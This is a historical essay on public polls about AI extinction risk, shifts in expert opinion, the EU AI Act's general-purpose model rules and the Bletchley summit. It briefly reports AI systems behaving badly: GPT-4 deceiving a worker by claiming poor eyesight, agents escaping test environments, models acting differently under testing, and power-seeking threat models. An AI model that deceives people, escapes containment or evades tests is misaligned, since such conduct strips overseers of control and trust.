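The research group Rethink Priorities polled the public on the same 22 words within days. The AI Policy Institute, a new advocacy group, later did so in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, as did the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*. The two Harvard results in the table come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

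| Date | Who answered | Share who agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–3 June 2023 | 2,407 US adults | 59% |
| 18–21 July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | 70% |
| 9–13 October 2023 | At least 1,090 adults in each of nine countries | From 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea |
| 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates | About 40% |
| 11 March 2026 | 89 people at a Harvard book talk | 93% before the talk, 96% after |

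These figures do not form a trend, because the samples differ in almost every respect. The two American polls of 2023 were taken only seven weeks apart but differ by 11 points, which is more than chance alone would normally produce. The AI Policy Institute, which found the higher figure, says it wants to use polling to press lawmakers into action. It was also careless with its numbers, giving both 83% and 86% in its press release for the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. The British government's summary quotes the sentence without the words "from AI". If respondents saw that version, some may have been agreeing only that extinction is worth preventing.

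The low figure for Harvard undergraduates may have more to do with age than with the year. Rethink Priorities had already found that Americans aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree.

People could agree with the statement without being very worried about AI. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 68% worried about AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" at most, about the same as in April. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. AI Impacts found from American surveys that most people agree with the statement but are more concerned about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics when asked to compare threats. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 23.4% of those asked why they disagreed rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, while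 others thought that different threats were more urgent.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues on practical grounds that talking directly about extinction will not build the public movement that AI policy needs. The polls fit that argument, since a warning can win majority agreement without giving many people a reason to act.

The Harvard talk of 2026 provides a rare test of the effect of the arguments themselves, because the same people estimated the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment before and after an hour of argument, with no change in the technology in between. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes and then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised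 their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. These results can't be used to measure public opinion, because the audience had chosen to hear about the book.

Some of the newcomers may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and the speaker and his interviewer ran the survey. Still, the result suggests that the arguments can shift the views of interested people who are new to them, but have much less effect on people who already know them.

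### Two papers from before and after

Hendrycks also co-wrote two much longer works on the subject, one before ChatGPT's release and one after. He and Mantas Mazeika posted "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" in June 2022. Three weeks after the statement, in June 2023, they and Thomas Woodside posted "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks".

The 2022 paper is a guide for machine learning researchers who want to judge whether their own work makes disaster more or less likely. It borrows from safety engineering, where a simple decomposition of risk is

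risk ≈ hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The paper divides risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. If the hazard is a wet floor, exposure depends on how many people cross it, and vulnerability on how badly a fall would hurt them. For AI, alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness reduces vulnerability. The paper lists eight speculative dangers, including weaponisation, deception and power-seeking, and warns that making a system safer by making it more capable in general may bring the danger closer. It also includes a questionnaire that researchers can fill in about their projects.

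The 2023 paper covers many of the same dangers but organises them by cause: malicious use, competitive races, accidents in careless organisations, and AI systems that escape control. It includes short fictional scenarios and recommendations for governments, such as making developers legally liable for harm. It also draws on events after June 2022, such as someone instructing ChaosGPT, a program built on OpenAI's models, to destroy humanity.

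The later paper seems to have collected several times as many citations. Growth of the field explains little of that gap, since most of the growth came in 2024 and afterwards, when both papers were available. The same authors' newer work seems to have superseded the earlier paper. Someone who needed a single reference for the dangers of AI would find the 2023 overview more useful than a guide to assessing research projects, regardless of public attention. The overview's timing probably helped too, because it came out just as many newcomers were looking for an introduction. Comparing the two papers can't separate these explanations, because they differ in audience and evidence as well as date.

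### Hinton had already met the argument

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave the extinction statement much of its scientific authority. They had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, and until 2023 neither was known for warning about extinction. The likely explanations for their change of mind are that powerful systems made old arguments credible, or that the two men had never seriously considered those arguments before.

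A 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Nick Bostrom describes a conversation between Bostrom and Hinton that the reporter heard at a meeting in London. Hinton did not expect machines to match people before 2070, but he described himself as being in the "hopeless" camp and predicted that governments would use the technology to terrorise people. He also said that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. When Bostrom asked why he continued the research, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

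He therefore already accepted that control would be difficult, but he changed his forecast of when machines would become smarter than people. In May 2023 he told the *New York Times* that he used to think this was 30 to 50 years away or more. Two days later he estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

Hinton gave technical reasons for changing his mind. He had spent years trying to make computers learn more like brains, assuming this would improve them. By early 2023 he had come to suspect that digital systems already learned in a better way. Thousands of copies of one model can each train on different material and then pool what they have learned by sharing changes to their connections, whereas people pass on knowledge slowly, through language. Large models also contained far more knowledge than any person has, despite having perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain.

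Bostrom's "Superintelligence" had listed easy copying and shared memory among the advantages of digital minds nine years earlier. Hinton seems to have reached the same point through his own research, so it isn't clear that he got it from the book. ChatGPT may not have been the system that changed his mind. He has often cited PaLM, a Google model from April 2022 that could explain why a joke was funny. The public could not use PaLM, but Hinton worked at Google.

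### Bengio had endorsed the book

Bengio's case is more mixed. In January 2015 he told *Popular Science* that fear of AI was out of proportion to reality, and that researchers would be baffled if they could soon build a machine as intelligent as a mouse. But he was familiar with the arguments about AI risk. In January 2017 he spoke about human-level AI at a Future of Life Institute conference where Bostrom and Stuart Russell also spoke. In 2019 he endorsed Russell's "Human Compatible" as essential reading, and the pause letter later cited the book.

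He said his view changed in the months after ChatGPT's release. In July 2023, he told a US Senate committee that he and other leading scientists had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within two decades, possibly within a few years. Hinton gave a similar explanation for his own change of mind.

But in an essay that August, Bengio admitted that he had not paid enough attention to the possibility of losing control. He suggested that researchers want to feel good about their work and so find it hard to accept that it could do great harm. He had praised Russell's book but had not changed his own research because of it. He had engaged with the arguments only shallowly before ChatGPT gave him a reason to return to them.

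Hinton and Bengio were both explaining why they had changed their minds, and people do not always know their own reasons. Their remarks from 2015 are better evidence because neither man knew then what he would later believe. Those remarks support the first explanation more strongly for Hinton than for Bengio.

### The researchers who were not persuaded

LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, had known Hinton and Bengio for decades and saw the same systems they did. He had also addressed the older arguments in 2019, when he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that people seek dominance because of evolution, and that a machine would have no such drive unless someone built it in. Russell objected on Facebook that a robot cannot fetch coffee if it is dead, so almost any goal gives it a reason to protect itself. Bengio joined the thread and asked LeCun to respond.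 LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

ChatGPT did not change Yann LeCun's mind. He considered language models a detour on the way to human-level AI because they did not understand the physical world and could not really plan. In June 2023 he told the BBC that fears of an AI takeover were "preposterously ridiculous". His employer, Meta, had a commercial interest in avoiding strict regulation, but LeCun had reached his position years before regulation became a serious prospect.

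The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had also engaged with the arguments early. In a *New York Times* article of October 2019, she criticised Bostrom and Russell's idea that a machine with superhuman intelligence would pursue a badly stated goal without grasping what people meant. She doubted that intelligence could be separated from common sense and values. In June 2023 she and LeCun debated Bengio and Max Tegmark in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. About two-thirds of the audience thought so beforehand, and by the end opinion had shifted a few percentage points towards LeCun and Mitchell.

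These two had engaged with the issue, and they probably remained unconvinced because they disagreed with Hinton about more than dates. Hinton already doubted that people could control a smarter machine, so he only had to conclude that one was coming soon. LeCun believed that such machines were not near and would not have dangerous goals, and an impressive chatbot is evidence against the first belief at most.

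Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys also came to expect faster progress without raising their estimates of extinction risk. The main extinction questions set no deadline, so a researcher could feel much greater urgency and still give the same answer. Hinton might have done so, since he was already in the "hopeless" camp in 2015.

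## General-purpose models in the EU AI Act: proposals made before ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Before the proposal could become law, the Council, which represents national governments, and the elected Parliament had to adopt their own positions and then agree on a common text. Every draft is dated, so readers can check which rules for general-purpose AI were drafted before ChatGPT and which came later.

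The Commission's draft sorted AI systems into risk categories by their "intended purpose". It banned a few uses and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants, but it had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* points out that a system designed without a specific use automatically escaped the high-risk category. A company that used OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose, to screen applicants would have had to meet the requirements, but OpenAI would not.

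### The case for covering developers

The Commission heard about this gap within four months. Researchers from Cambridge and Valencia wrote in response to its public consultation that it was unclear whether the requirements applied to GPT-3's developer or to the company adapting it, and that this ambiguity could create loopholes. They urged the Commission to act "now, before these systems become more dominant in the market" (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*). The Future of Life Institute had published its own response, the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), six days earlier.

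Some of the Cambridge researchers worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but their submission did not mention extinction. They wrote about loopholes, testing and harm to society. The Future of Life Institute took a similar approach in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022), which argued that small European firms could not make somebody else's model comply with the law, and that a single flaw, such as GPT-3's bias against Muslims, could spread to hundreds of products. The paper took much of its argument about small firms from ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI.

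In an opinion for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards noted that a company adapting a model usually cannot see the training data or force the supplier to change anything. Open Future, a group that campaigns for open-source software, includes her opinion in *AI Act and Open Source*, its timeline of the negotiations. In October 2022, ten civil society organisations signed a letter asking for duties on developers. On 24 November, six days before ChatGPT's release, Mozilla (2022) warned again about the burden on small firms.

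### From exemption to duties

The Slovenian government, which chaired the Council's negotiations in late 2021, added general-purpose AI to the draft to exempt it. Its text of 29 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), included a new article saying that selling such a system would not by itself trigger any of the Act's requirements. A year before ChatGPT made the term familiar, the same draft mentioned "generative AI systems" that produce text, video or images.

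France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed the exemption. Its text of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), covered any general-purpose system that might serve a high-risk use. Developers would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, documentation and cybersecurity. They would check their own compliance and help the companies that built on their systems. The text exempted small and medium-sized firms, as well as any developer that in good faith ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions and had no good reason to expect misuse.

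The Future of Life Institute had proposed its own articles shortly before, also numbered 4a to 4c. Both texts defined general-purpose AI with nearly the same list of functions, from speech recognition to translation. The institute was probably borrowing from the Council rather than the reverse, since the Slovenian draft had used that list six months earlier. The institute also knew that the French were considering moving the article to 4a.

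In late September 2022 the Czech government, which had taken over the Council presidency from France, weakened the French plan. The requirements would no longer apply directly. The Commission would first study their likely effects and then decide in a separate legal act how to apply them.

The Council adopted this approach on 6 December 2022 (Council of the EU, *General Approach on AI Act*, 2022). ChatGPT had been public for six days, but Open Future reports that the provisions on general-purpose AI had not changed since September. The definition was older, since the version Muller quoted in a statement to the German parliament matches the French wording from May. The Council had therefore decided to regulate general-purpose AI independently of ChatGPT, though it had postponed deciding how.

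### Industry's objections

In September 2022, ten industry associations opposed the French plan in a joint statement, BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*. They called the plan a "fundamental departure" from the Act's original objective and said it would hurt open-source developers. BusinessEurope, which represents employers, said that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic" of a law based on risk.

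The US government argued that suppliers often cannot see how customers use their systems, so managing the risks of every use would be very burdensome and sometimes impossible. This was the reverse of Edwards's objection. A developer does not know a hospital's patients, and the hospital does not know how the developer trained the model. Both arguments are good reasons not to put all the duties on one side. The civil society letter of October 2022 asked legislators to divide the duties according to each company's control and resources.

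Alex Engler and Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, preferred a voluntary code of conduct for developers. They also wanted to exempt the release of open-source models. Governments and legislators returned to both ideas a year later.

### Parliament's rules and the resistance to them

Parliament had paid less attention to the subject than the Council. Its two lead committees did not mention general-purpose AI in their joint draft of April 2022, although the legal affairs committee voted for limited duties later that year. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023.

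On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted a position with separate duties for developers of "foundation models", large models that others can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have to identify and reduce risks, test their models and document them, regardless of how the models were eventually used. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) credits Parliament with bringing this distinction into the legislative debate. GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement had appeared by then, so the change cannot be attributed to ChatGPT's release alone.

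The Future of Life Institute had changed its argument too, though it still wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI. In May 2022 it had relied on bias and the costs to small firms. Its July 2023 paper for the final negotiations opened with the warnings of "eminent pioneers" about the safety of advanced AI (Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*). By then it could appeal to warnings that legislators had seen on the news.

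Opposition to Parliament's approach also grew. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper proposing that developers of foundation models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, without penalties at first. France and Germany had young companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that hoped to compete with OpenAI. Gstrein and colleagues also count Spain among the opposing governments.

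The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, five weeks after the Bletchley summit. They kept binding duties and reserved the strictest for the most capable models. In October, the Commission had suggested two levels of duties, an idea that Open Future says resembled its own July proposal. France continued to object that the threshold for the upper level was too low and the rules on disclosing training data too broad, but gave way when national ambassadors approved the text.

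### What survived of the early proposals

Under the final Act, all developers of general-purpose models must document them, inform companies that build on them, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers have further duties for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) explains that the law presumes a model has such capabilities when its training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

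The table compares the main proposals from before ChatGPT's release with the final law.

| Proposal | Who made it | Final Act | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duties for the original developer | Future of Life Institute and others | Applies to every general-purpose model, with partial exemptions for open source | Kept |
| Safety information for companies that build on the system | Future of Life Institute | Developers must give these companies documentation | Kept |
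| Exemption for open-source models | Engler and Renda, Mozilla | Exempts them from some duties unless they pose systemic risk | Partly kept |
| Attacks by testers to find weaknesses | Clarke and colleagues | Compulsory for models with systemic risk | Changed |
| Assessment of foreseeable misuse | Future of Life Institute | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks | Changed |
| Evaluation of harm to society | Clarke and colleagues | Part of the definition of systemic risk | Changed |
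| European database of safety incidents | Clarke and colleagues | Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents | Changed |
| Registration of every general-purpose system | Future of Life Institute | The Commission lists models with systemic risk | Changed |
| High-risk requirements for every general-purpose system | Future of Life Institute | Separate duties for models | Dropped |
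| Assessment by an outside body before release | Future of Life Institute | Developers must evaluate models with systemic risk, but the Act does not require an outside body | Dropped |

Legislators accepted the central demand, that developers should share responsibility, but often limited the specific safeguards to the most capable models. The idea could have reached the law through the consultation responses. The institute also says that Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament, suggested a version of its recommendation in a draft opinion. But ALLAI, Edwards and others were making the same case, so no single group can claim the credit.

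The compute threshold has no close equivalent in the proposals of 2021 and 2022. Clarke and colleagues suggested that a public database might one day record the computing used to build a system, but only as information. GPT-3, their main example and the model that first worried them, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, roughly a thirtieth of the eventual threshold, so the strictest rules would not automatically have covered it.

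### How much ChatGPT added

The EU would probably have regulated general-purpose AI in some form without ChatGPT, since the Council had already agreed to do so. But the Commission would have had to write the requirements later, with industry and the US government pressing for weak ones. After ChatGPT, legislators put the requirements into the Act itself and created the AI Office within the Commission to enforce them. According to a Council of the EU note from late 2023, they created the office because the government chairing the talks thought rules for models needed more centralised oversight.

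Open Future describes the earlier debate as "relatively marginal" and says that ChatGPT "super-charges" it. This supports the claim from within the Future of Life Institute that ChatGPT made the problem impossible to ignore. Open Future had little reason to favor the institute's account, because it wanted lighter rules for open-source models than the institute's proposals would have imposed.

Some rules became less strict as attention grew. The French draft would have applied risk management and cybersecurity requirements to any general-purpose system that might serve a high-risk use. In the final Act, developers of models below the systemic-risk level have no comparable safety duties. But a developer could have avoided the French requirements by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, while the duties in the final Act apply regardless of such a disclaimer.

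### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff.

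Legislators postponed most of the high-risk requirements until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*. The rules on general-purpose models, which were missing from the Commission's original draft, therefore came into force before most of the high-risk requirements that were central to it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content.

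The Commission later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies' warnings about human extinction might be partly marketing, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She added that companies should not release systems they consider very dangerous.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from their test environments, asking how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The database that Clarke and colleagues proposed in 2021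 might have helped, but only with incidents the companies had noticed, and Virkkunen said they did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission was still studying the replies to its first requests, and she said formal investigations were possible.

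## The Bletchley summit and what its organisers read

While EU legislators were adding rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act, the British government was promising light regulation. In a white paper of 29 March 2023, it left existing regulators to oversee particular uses of AI and said specific action on the large models behind chatbots would be "premature". Seven months later, it brought 28 countries and the EU together at Bletchley Park to discuss how the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm.

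British politicians had heard of AI catastrophe long before ChatGPT. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the UN in 2019 whether AI would bring "pink-eyed terminators", as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), their history of British AI policy. His government's 2021 AI strategy ended with plans for work on catastrophic risks. Neither led to any rules. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had suggested that London host a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019, but it considered superintelligence a distraction from more mundane problems.

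### Ten weeks from white paper to summit announcement

| Date in 2023 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 29 March | The government publishes its white paper |
| 13 April | The investor Ian Hogarth warns of "God-like AI" in the *Financial Times* |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 26 May | *The Guardian* reports that Sunak is considering tighter rules |
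| 30 May | Scientists and executives sign the extinction statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit |
| 18 June | The government appoints Hogarth to lead its AI taskforce |
| Late October | The government publishes a discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place |

The extinction statement came too late to have started the change. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that Sunak and the three executives discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Two days later, *The Guardian* reported that the white paper was already out of date, according to CryptoSlate's *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak considering new rules to regulate AI*. The extinction statement was published four days after that report.

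The government's white paper had already mentioned existential risk, but only in passing, as an example of a high-impact, low-probability danger. At the meeting of 24 May, the prime minister himself discussed the subject with the people building the technology, and he told the public that he had.

The extinction statement helped the UK government justify the summit. Its announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited the previous week's warning from "dozens of leading experts", though at least 350 had signed. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) later described policymakers as "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit. But he seems to have had the idea before the statement. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the heads of the three laboratories had argued in May that Britain could lead an international summit.

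Those executives all signed the extinction statement on 30 May, so Sunak had met three of its most prominent signatories before the public read it. The statement's publication therefore did not start the change, but its signatories may have influenced it.

ChatGPT's release was not enough on its own either, because the government still chose light regulation four months later. GPT-4 is harder to rule out because it came out only 15 days before the white paper, which officials had probably almost finished by then. The pause letter, Hogarth's essay and Hinton's departure from Google also came between the white paper's completion and the May meeting, so the dates don't show which of these events changed the government's approach. Hayward (2023), in *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?*, linked the tougher tone to both the scientists' "apocalyptic warnings" and public panic about ChatGPT.

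### Hogarth's essay

Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, and had signed the pause letter. His *Financial Times* essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023) began with a dinner in London that February, where he asked an AI researcher how far away AGI was. The researcher told him, "It's possible from now onwards."

Hogarth argued that a few companies were racing to build machines they could not control, without asking anyone else. The computing power used to train the largest models had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years, and new abilities appeared in sudden jumps. Work on safety had not kept up. In 2021, fewer than 100 people at the main laboratories worked on alignment, including about 2% of DeepMind's staff and 7% of OpenAI's. Hogarth compared this with the first nuclear test in 1945. Physicists had worried that the bomb might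 ignite the atmosphere, but they understood enough to calculate beforehand that it almost certainly would not, whereas nobody could do a similar calculation for a large language model.

Hogarth proposed treating the most ambitious AI research like work on dangerous viruses. Companies could try to build "God-like AI" only inside a highly secure facility, and could sell it only after proving it safe. He also wanted governments to question AI executives under oath and to turn their companies into an international body like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

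Much of the material Hogarth gave newspaper readers was older than ChatGPT. He quoted Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who in 2011 had called AI the "number one risk for this century". He also retold a story from a 2021 lecture by Stuart Russell, in which an AI system asked to make the oceans less acidic succeeds by using up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. The staffing figures came from a report that Hogarth had co-written in 2021. But he could now add that GPT-4 had asked a worker for help with an online test and falsely told him it was a person with poor eyesight.

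In his essay, Hogarth expected that only a catastrophe would make governments take notice. Sunak announced the summit eight weeks after the essay, though no catastrophe had occurred. It is unclear whether the essay influenced Sunak, and his government adopted neither the secure facility nor the international laboratory. But ministers appointed Hogarth in June, which showed they were comfortable with an adviser who had publicly warned that AI could destroy humanity.

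### Advisers and their critics

The government had set up Hogarth's taskforce with £100 million to build Britain's own capacity in large AI models and to encourage their use. Under Hogarth, the taskforce put much more emphasis on safety. Yoshua Bengio became an adviser, and David Krueger, who had recommended Ngo's paper, joined as a researcher. The taskforce's partners included the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, and ARC Evals, which tested whether AI systems could threaten civilisation.

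Matt Clifford, who chaired a government research agency, represented Sunak in preparing the summit. Jess Whittlestone, one of the Cambridge researchers who had urged the European Commission to close the gap in its draft AI Act in 2021, now worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. She was arranging to spend one day a week in the government department responsible for AI.

Critics thought this network gave effective altruists too much influence. Three of the four organisations that partnered with the taskforce in September had received money from donors linked to the movement, and Krueger had received a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, called the focus on existential risk "a really dangerous distraction" from bias and other present harms. Jack Stilgoe, a policy lead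 at the publicly funded programme Responsible AI, feared that a narrow group would capture the taskforce's agenda.

Andrea Miotti, who worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, agreed that capture was a danger but was worried about different people. He thought effective altruists had become too close to the companies building AI and would be too gentle with them.

The government disputed that the movement had shaped its policy and said Clifford did not belong to the movement's core. Ministers attributed the change to the technology. In UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), they spoke of "significant new risks" alongside enormous opportunities. A spokesperson had said in May that some of the technology was moving too fast for anyone to know where it would lead.

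Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk who identifies as an effective altruist, gave a different reason. He said groups like his had been petitioning the government about AI for years, and he doubted that they had become any better at it. "I just think the world's gotten worse," he said. His account is close to a matched comparison, since similar organisations made similar arguments to the same government before and after ChatGPT. It suggests circumstances mattered more than persuasion, although a lobbyist accused of having too much influence has a reason to play it down.

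Clifford's remarks at an effective altruism conference in June fit Belfield's account. Clifford said that most people in policy did not know the arguments about AI risk that most of the audience knew well, and he urged his listeners to join the government. Officials had apparently learned little about the subject from the years of petitioning, but that work had produced experienced people whom ministers could recruit as soon as they wanted advice.

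Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, puts more weight on how policymakers understood the situation. She finds that the release of well-known AI models in late 2022 and early 2023 created a sense of crisis, and that Britain changed its approach in response to this and to talk of a threat to humanity. In her view, the ability to set the political agenda on digital technology is becoming a distinct form of power. Her account helps to explain why ministers wanted advisers on extinction. However, the white paper suggests that any sense of crisis did not change policy until April or May 2023.

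The influence of British advisers also cannot explain why other governments became interested in AI at the same time. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* studies the summit together with the G7's Hiroshima process and reports by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, two other early international responses to the same technology. The advisers may still have influenced how Britain acted on its interest in AI, including its decision to concentrate on frontier models.

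### The sources for "loss of control"

Shortly before the summit, the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper with 279 footnotes. Its section on "loss of control" describes two ways people might lose power over AI. They might hand over so many decisions that they could no longer take them back, or AI systems might actively seek influence. To seek influence, a system would need both the disposition and the ability. A criminal or terrorist could deliberately give it that disposition, or it could have an unintended goal that leads it to seek power, as in Ngo's argument.

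Footnotes 248 to 279 give the sources for this part. The count below includes each distinct work once, under the year printed in the footnotes. It includes the extinction statement but not a general reference to the views of Hinton and Bengio. The government updated the page in April 2025, but none of the 40 works has a printed date later than 2023.

| Printed year | Works |
| --- | --- |
| 2021 or earlier | 13 |
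| 2022 | 11 |
| 2023 | 12 |
| None | 4 |

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the printed year alone doesn't show whether a work from 2022 came before or after it. Ngo's and Carlsmith's papers were both public before then. A US report on romance scams gives totals for all of 2022, so it must have come out afterwards. Two of the undated works are forum posts from 2019 and 2021. The footnotes date Daron Acemoglu's "Harms of AI" to 2023, but an earlier footnote in the same paper gives 2021.

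With these corrections, at least 18 of the 40 works were older than ChatGPT and at least 12 were newer. The other ten could belong to either group, so older works made up between 45% and 70% of the total. These are the 18:

| Point they support | Older works |
| --- | --- |
| AI systems already cause unexpected harm | Strickland on IBM's Watson (2019); Szalavitz on a patient denied pain treatment (2021); Whittaker and others on extremist content (2021) |
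| People have reasons to rely on AI, sometimes too much | *The Guardian* on a Google assistant (2018); Logg and others (2019); Suresh and others (2020); Acemoglu (2021); Brookings (2021) |
| Control could slip away gradually | "What Failure Looks Like" (2019); "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" (2021) |
| Some people might welcome AI as humanity's successor | Beckett on accelerationism (2017) |
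| AI systems can learn unintended goals | Amodei and others (2017); Krakovna and others (2020); Langosco and others (2021); Ngo (2022) |
| Such goals could lead AI to seek power | Bostrom's "Superintelligence" (2014); Carlsmith (2022) |
| Chatbots can win people's trust | Skjuve and others (2021) |

Several of these are studies or news stories about ordinary failures rather than part of the literature on AI risk. The officials used them to show that people already trust machines too much.

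The officials rely most on older AI risk literature when they explain why an AI system might turn against human control. They cite nine works, only one of them from 2023, for the claims that AI can learn unintended goals and that such goals could lead it to seek power. To show that experts were worried, they mostly cite news from 2023: Hinton and Bengio's warnings, the extinction statement and an interview with Russell.

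The British government cited Ngo's paper twice in October, after ICML had rejected it and before ICLR accepted it. The same part of the government's discussion paper also cited "Superintelligence" and Carlsmith's report. All three works had appeared in the pause letter's first footnote, and two more of the letter's twelve works appear elsewhere in the discussion paper.

The officials may not have found these works on their own. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who wrote "What Failure Looks Like", and Bengio both sat on the paper's review panel. But so did Arvind Narayanan, who had accused the pause letter of feeding hype. The officials called loss of control a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", and twice cited an essay co-written by Emily Bender that urged readers to focus on real harm instead.

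The discussion paper also came out more than four months after Sunak announced the summit. Its footnotes show which literature officials used to explain their concern, but they do not show that reading it caused that concern.

### Two papers written for the moment

In the week that Sunak met the executives, Toby Shevlane of DeepMind and 20 co-authors published "Model evaluation for extreme risks". The co-authors included staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Christiano. The paper concerns harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

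The paper proposes testing both whether a model could do something dangerous, such as carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people or help to build weapons, and whether it tends to use such abilities harmfully. Developers would run the tests during training and before release, and stop or delay a project if the results were worrying. They would also give outside researchers access to their models. The paper acknowledges that tests can miss dangers, particularly if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

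In July, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI published "Frontier AI Regulation" with co-authors including Whittlestone and people from OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argued that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and copies can spread quickly. It called for safety standards, a duty to report to regulators, and ways to enforce compliance, possibly including licences. It described voluntary action by companies as a useful first step, but not enough.

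| Proposal | Paper | Outcome at or around the summit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Both | Governments and developers agreed to work together on tests |
| Access for outside testers | Both | Britain created an institute to test models |
| Binding safety standards | Frontier AI Regulation | Not agreed |
| Reporting to government | Frontier AI Regulation | Not agreed, but a US order that week required it for the largest models |
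| Licences for developers | Frontier AI Regulation, as an option | Not agreed |

The summit moved towards the first paper's proposals but avoided most of the new obligations in the second. Testing could begin at once with the companies' consent, but licensing would have required a law. Critics also feared that licensing would protect the largest companies from competition, and some of their staff had helped write the second paper.

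The discussion paper cites Shevlane's paper but not Anderljung's. The government may have used ideas from Anderljung's paper without credit. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Whittlestone's employer, presented the paper to Sunak's AI advisers and senior officials. In September, the government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce and confirmed that the summit would focus on frontier AI.

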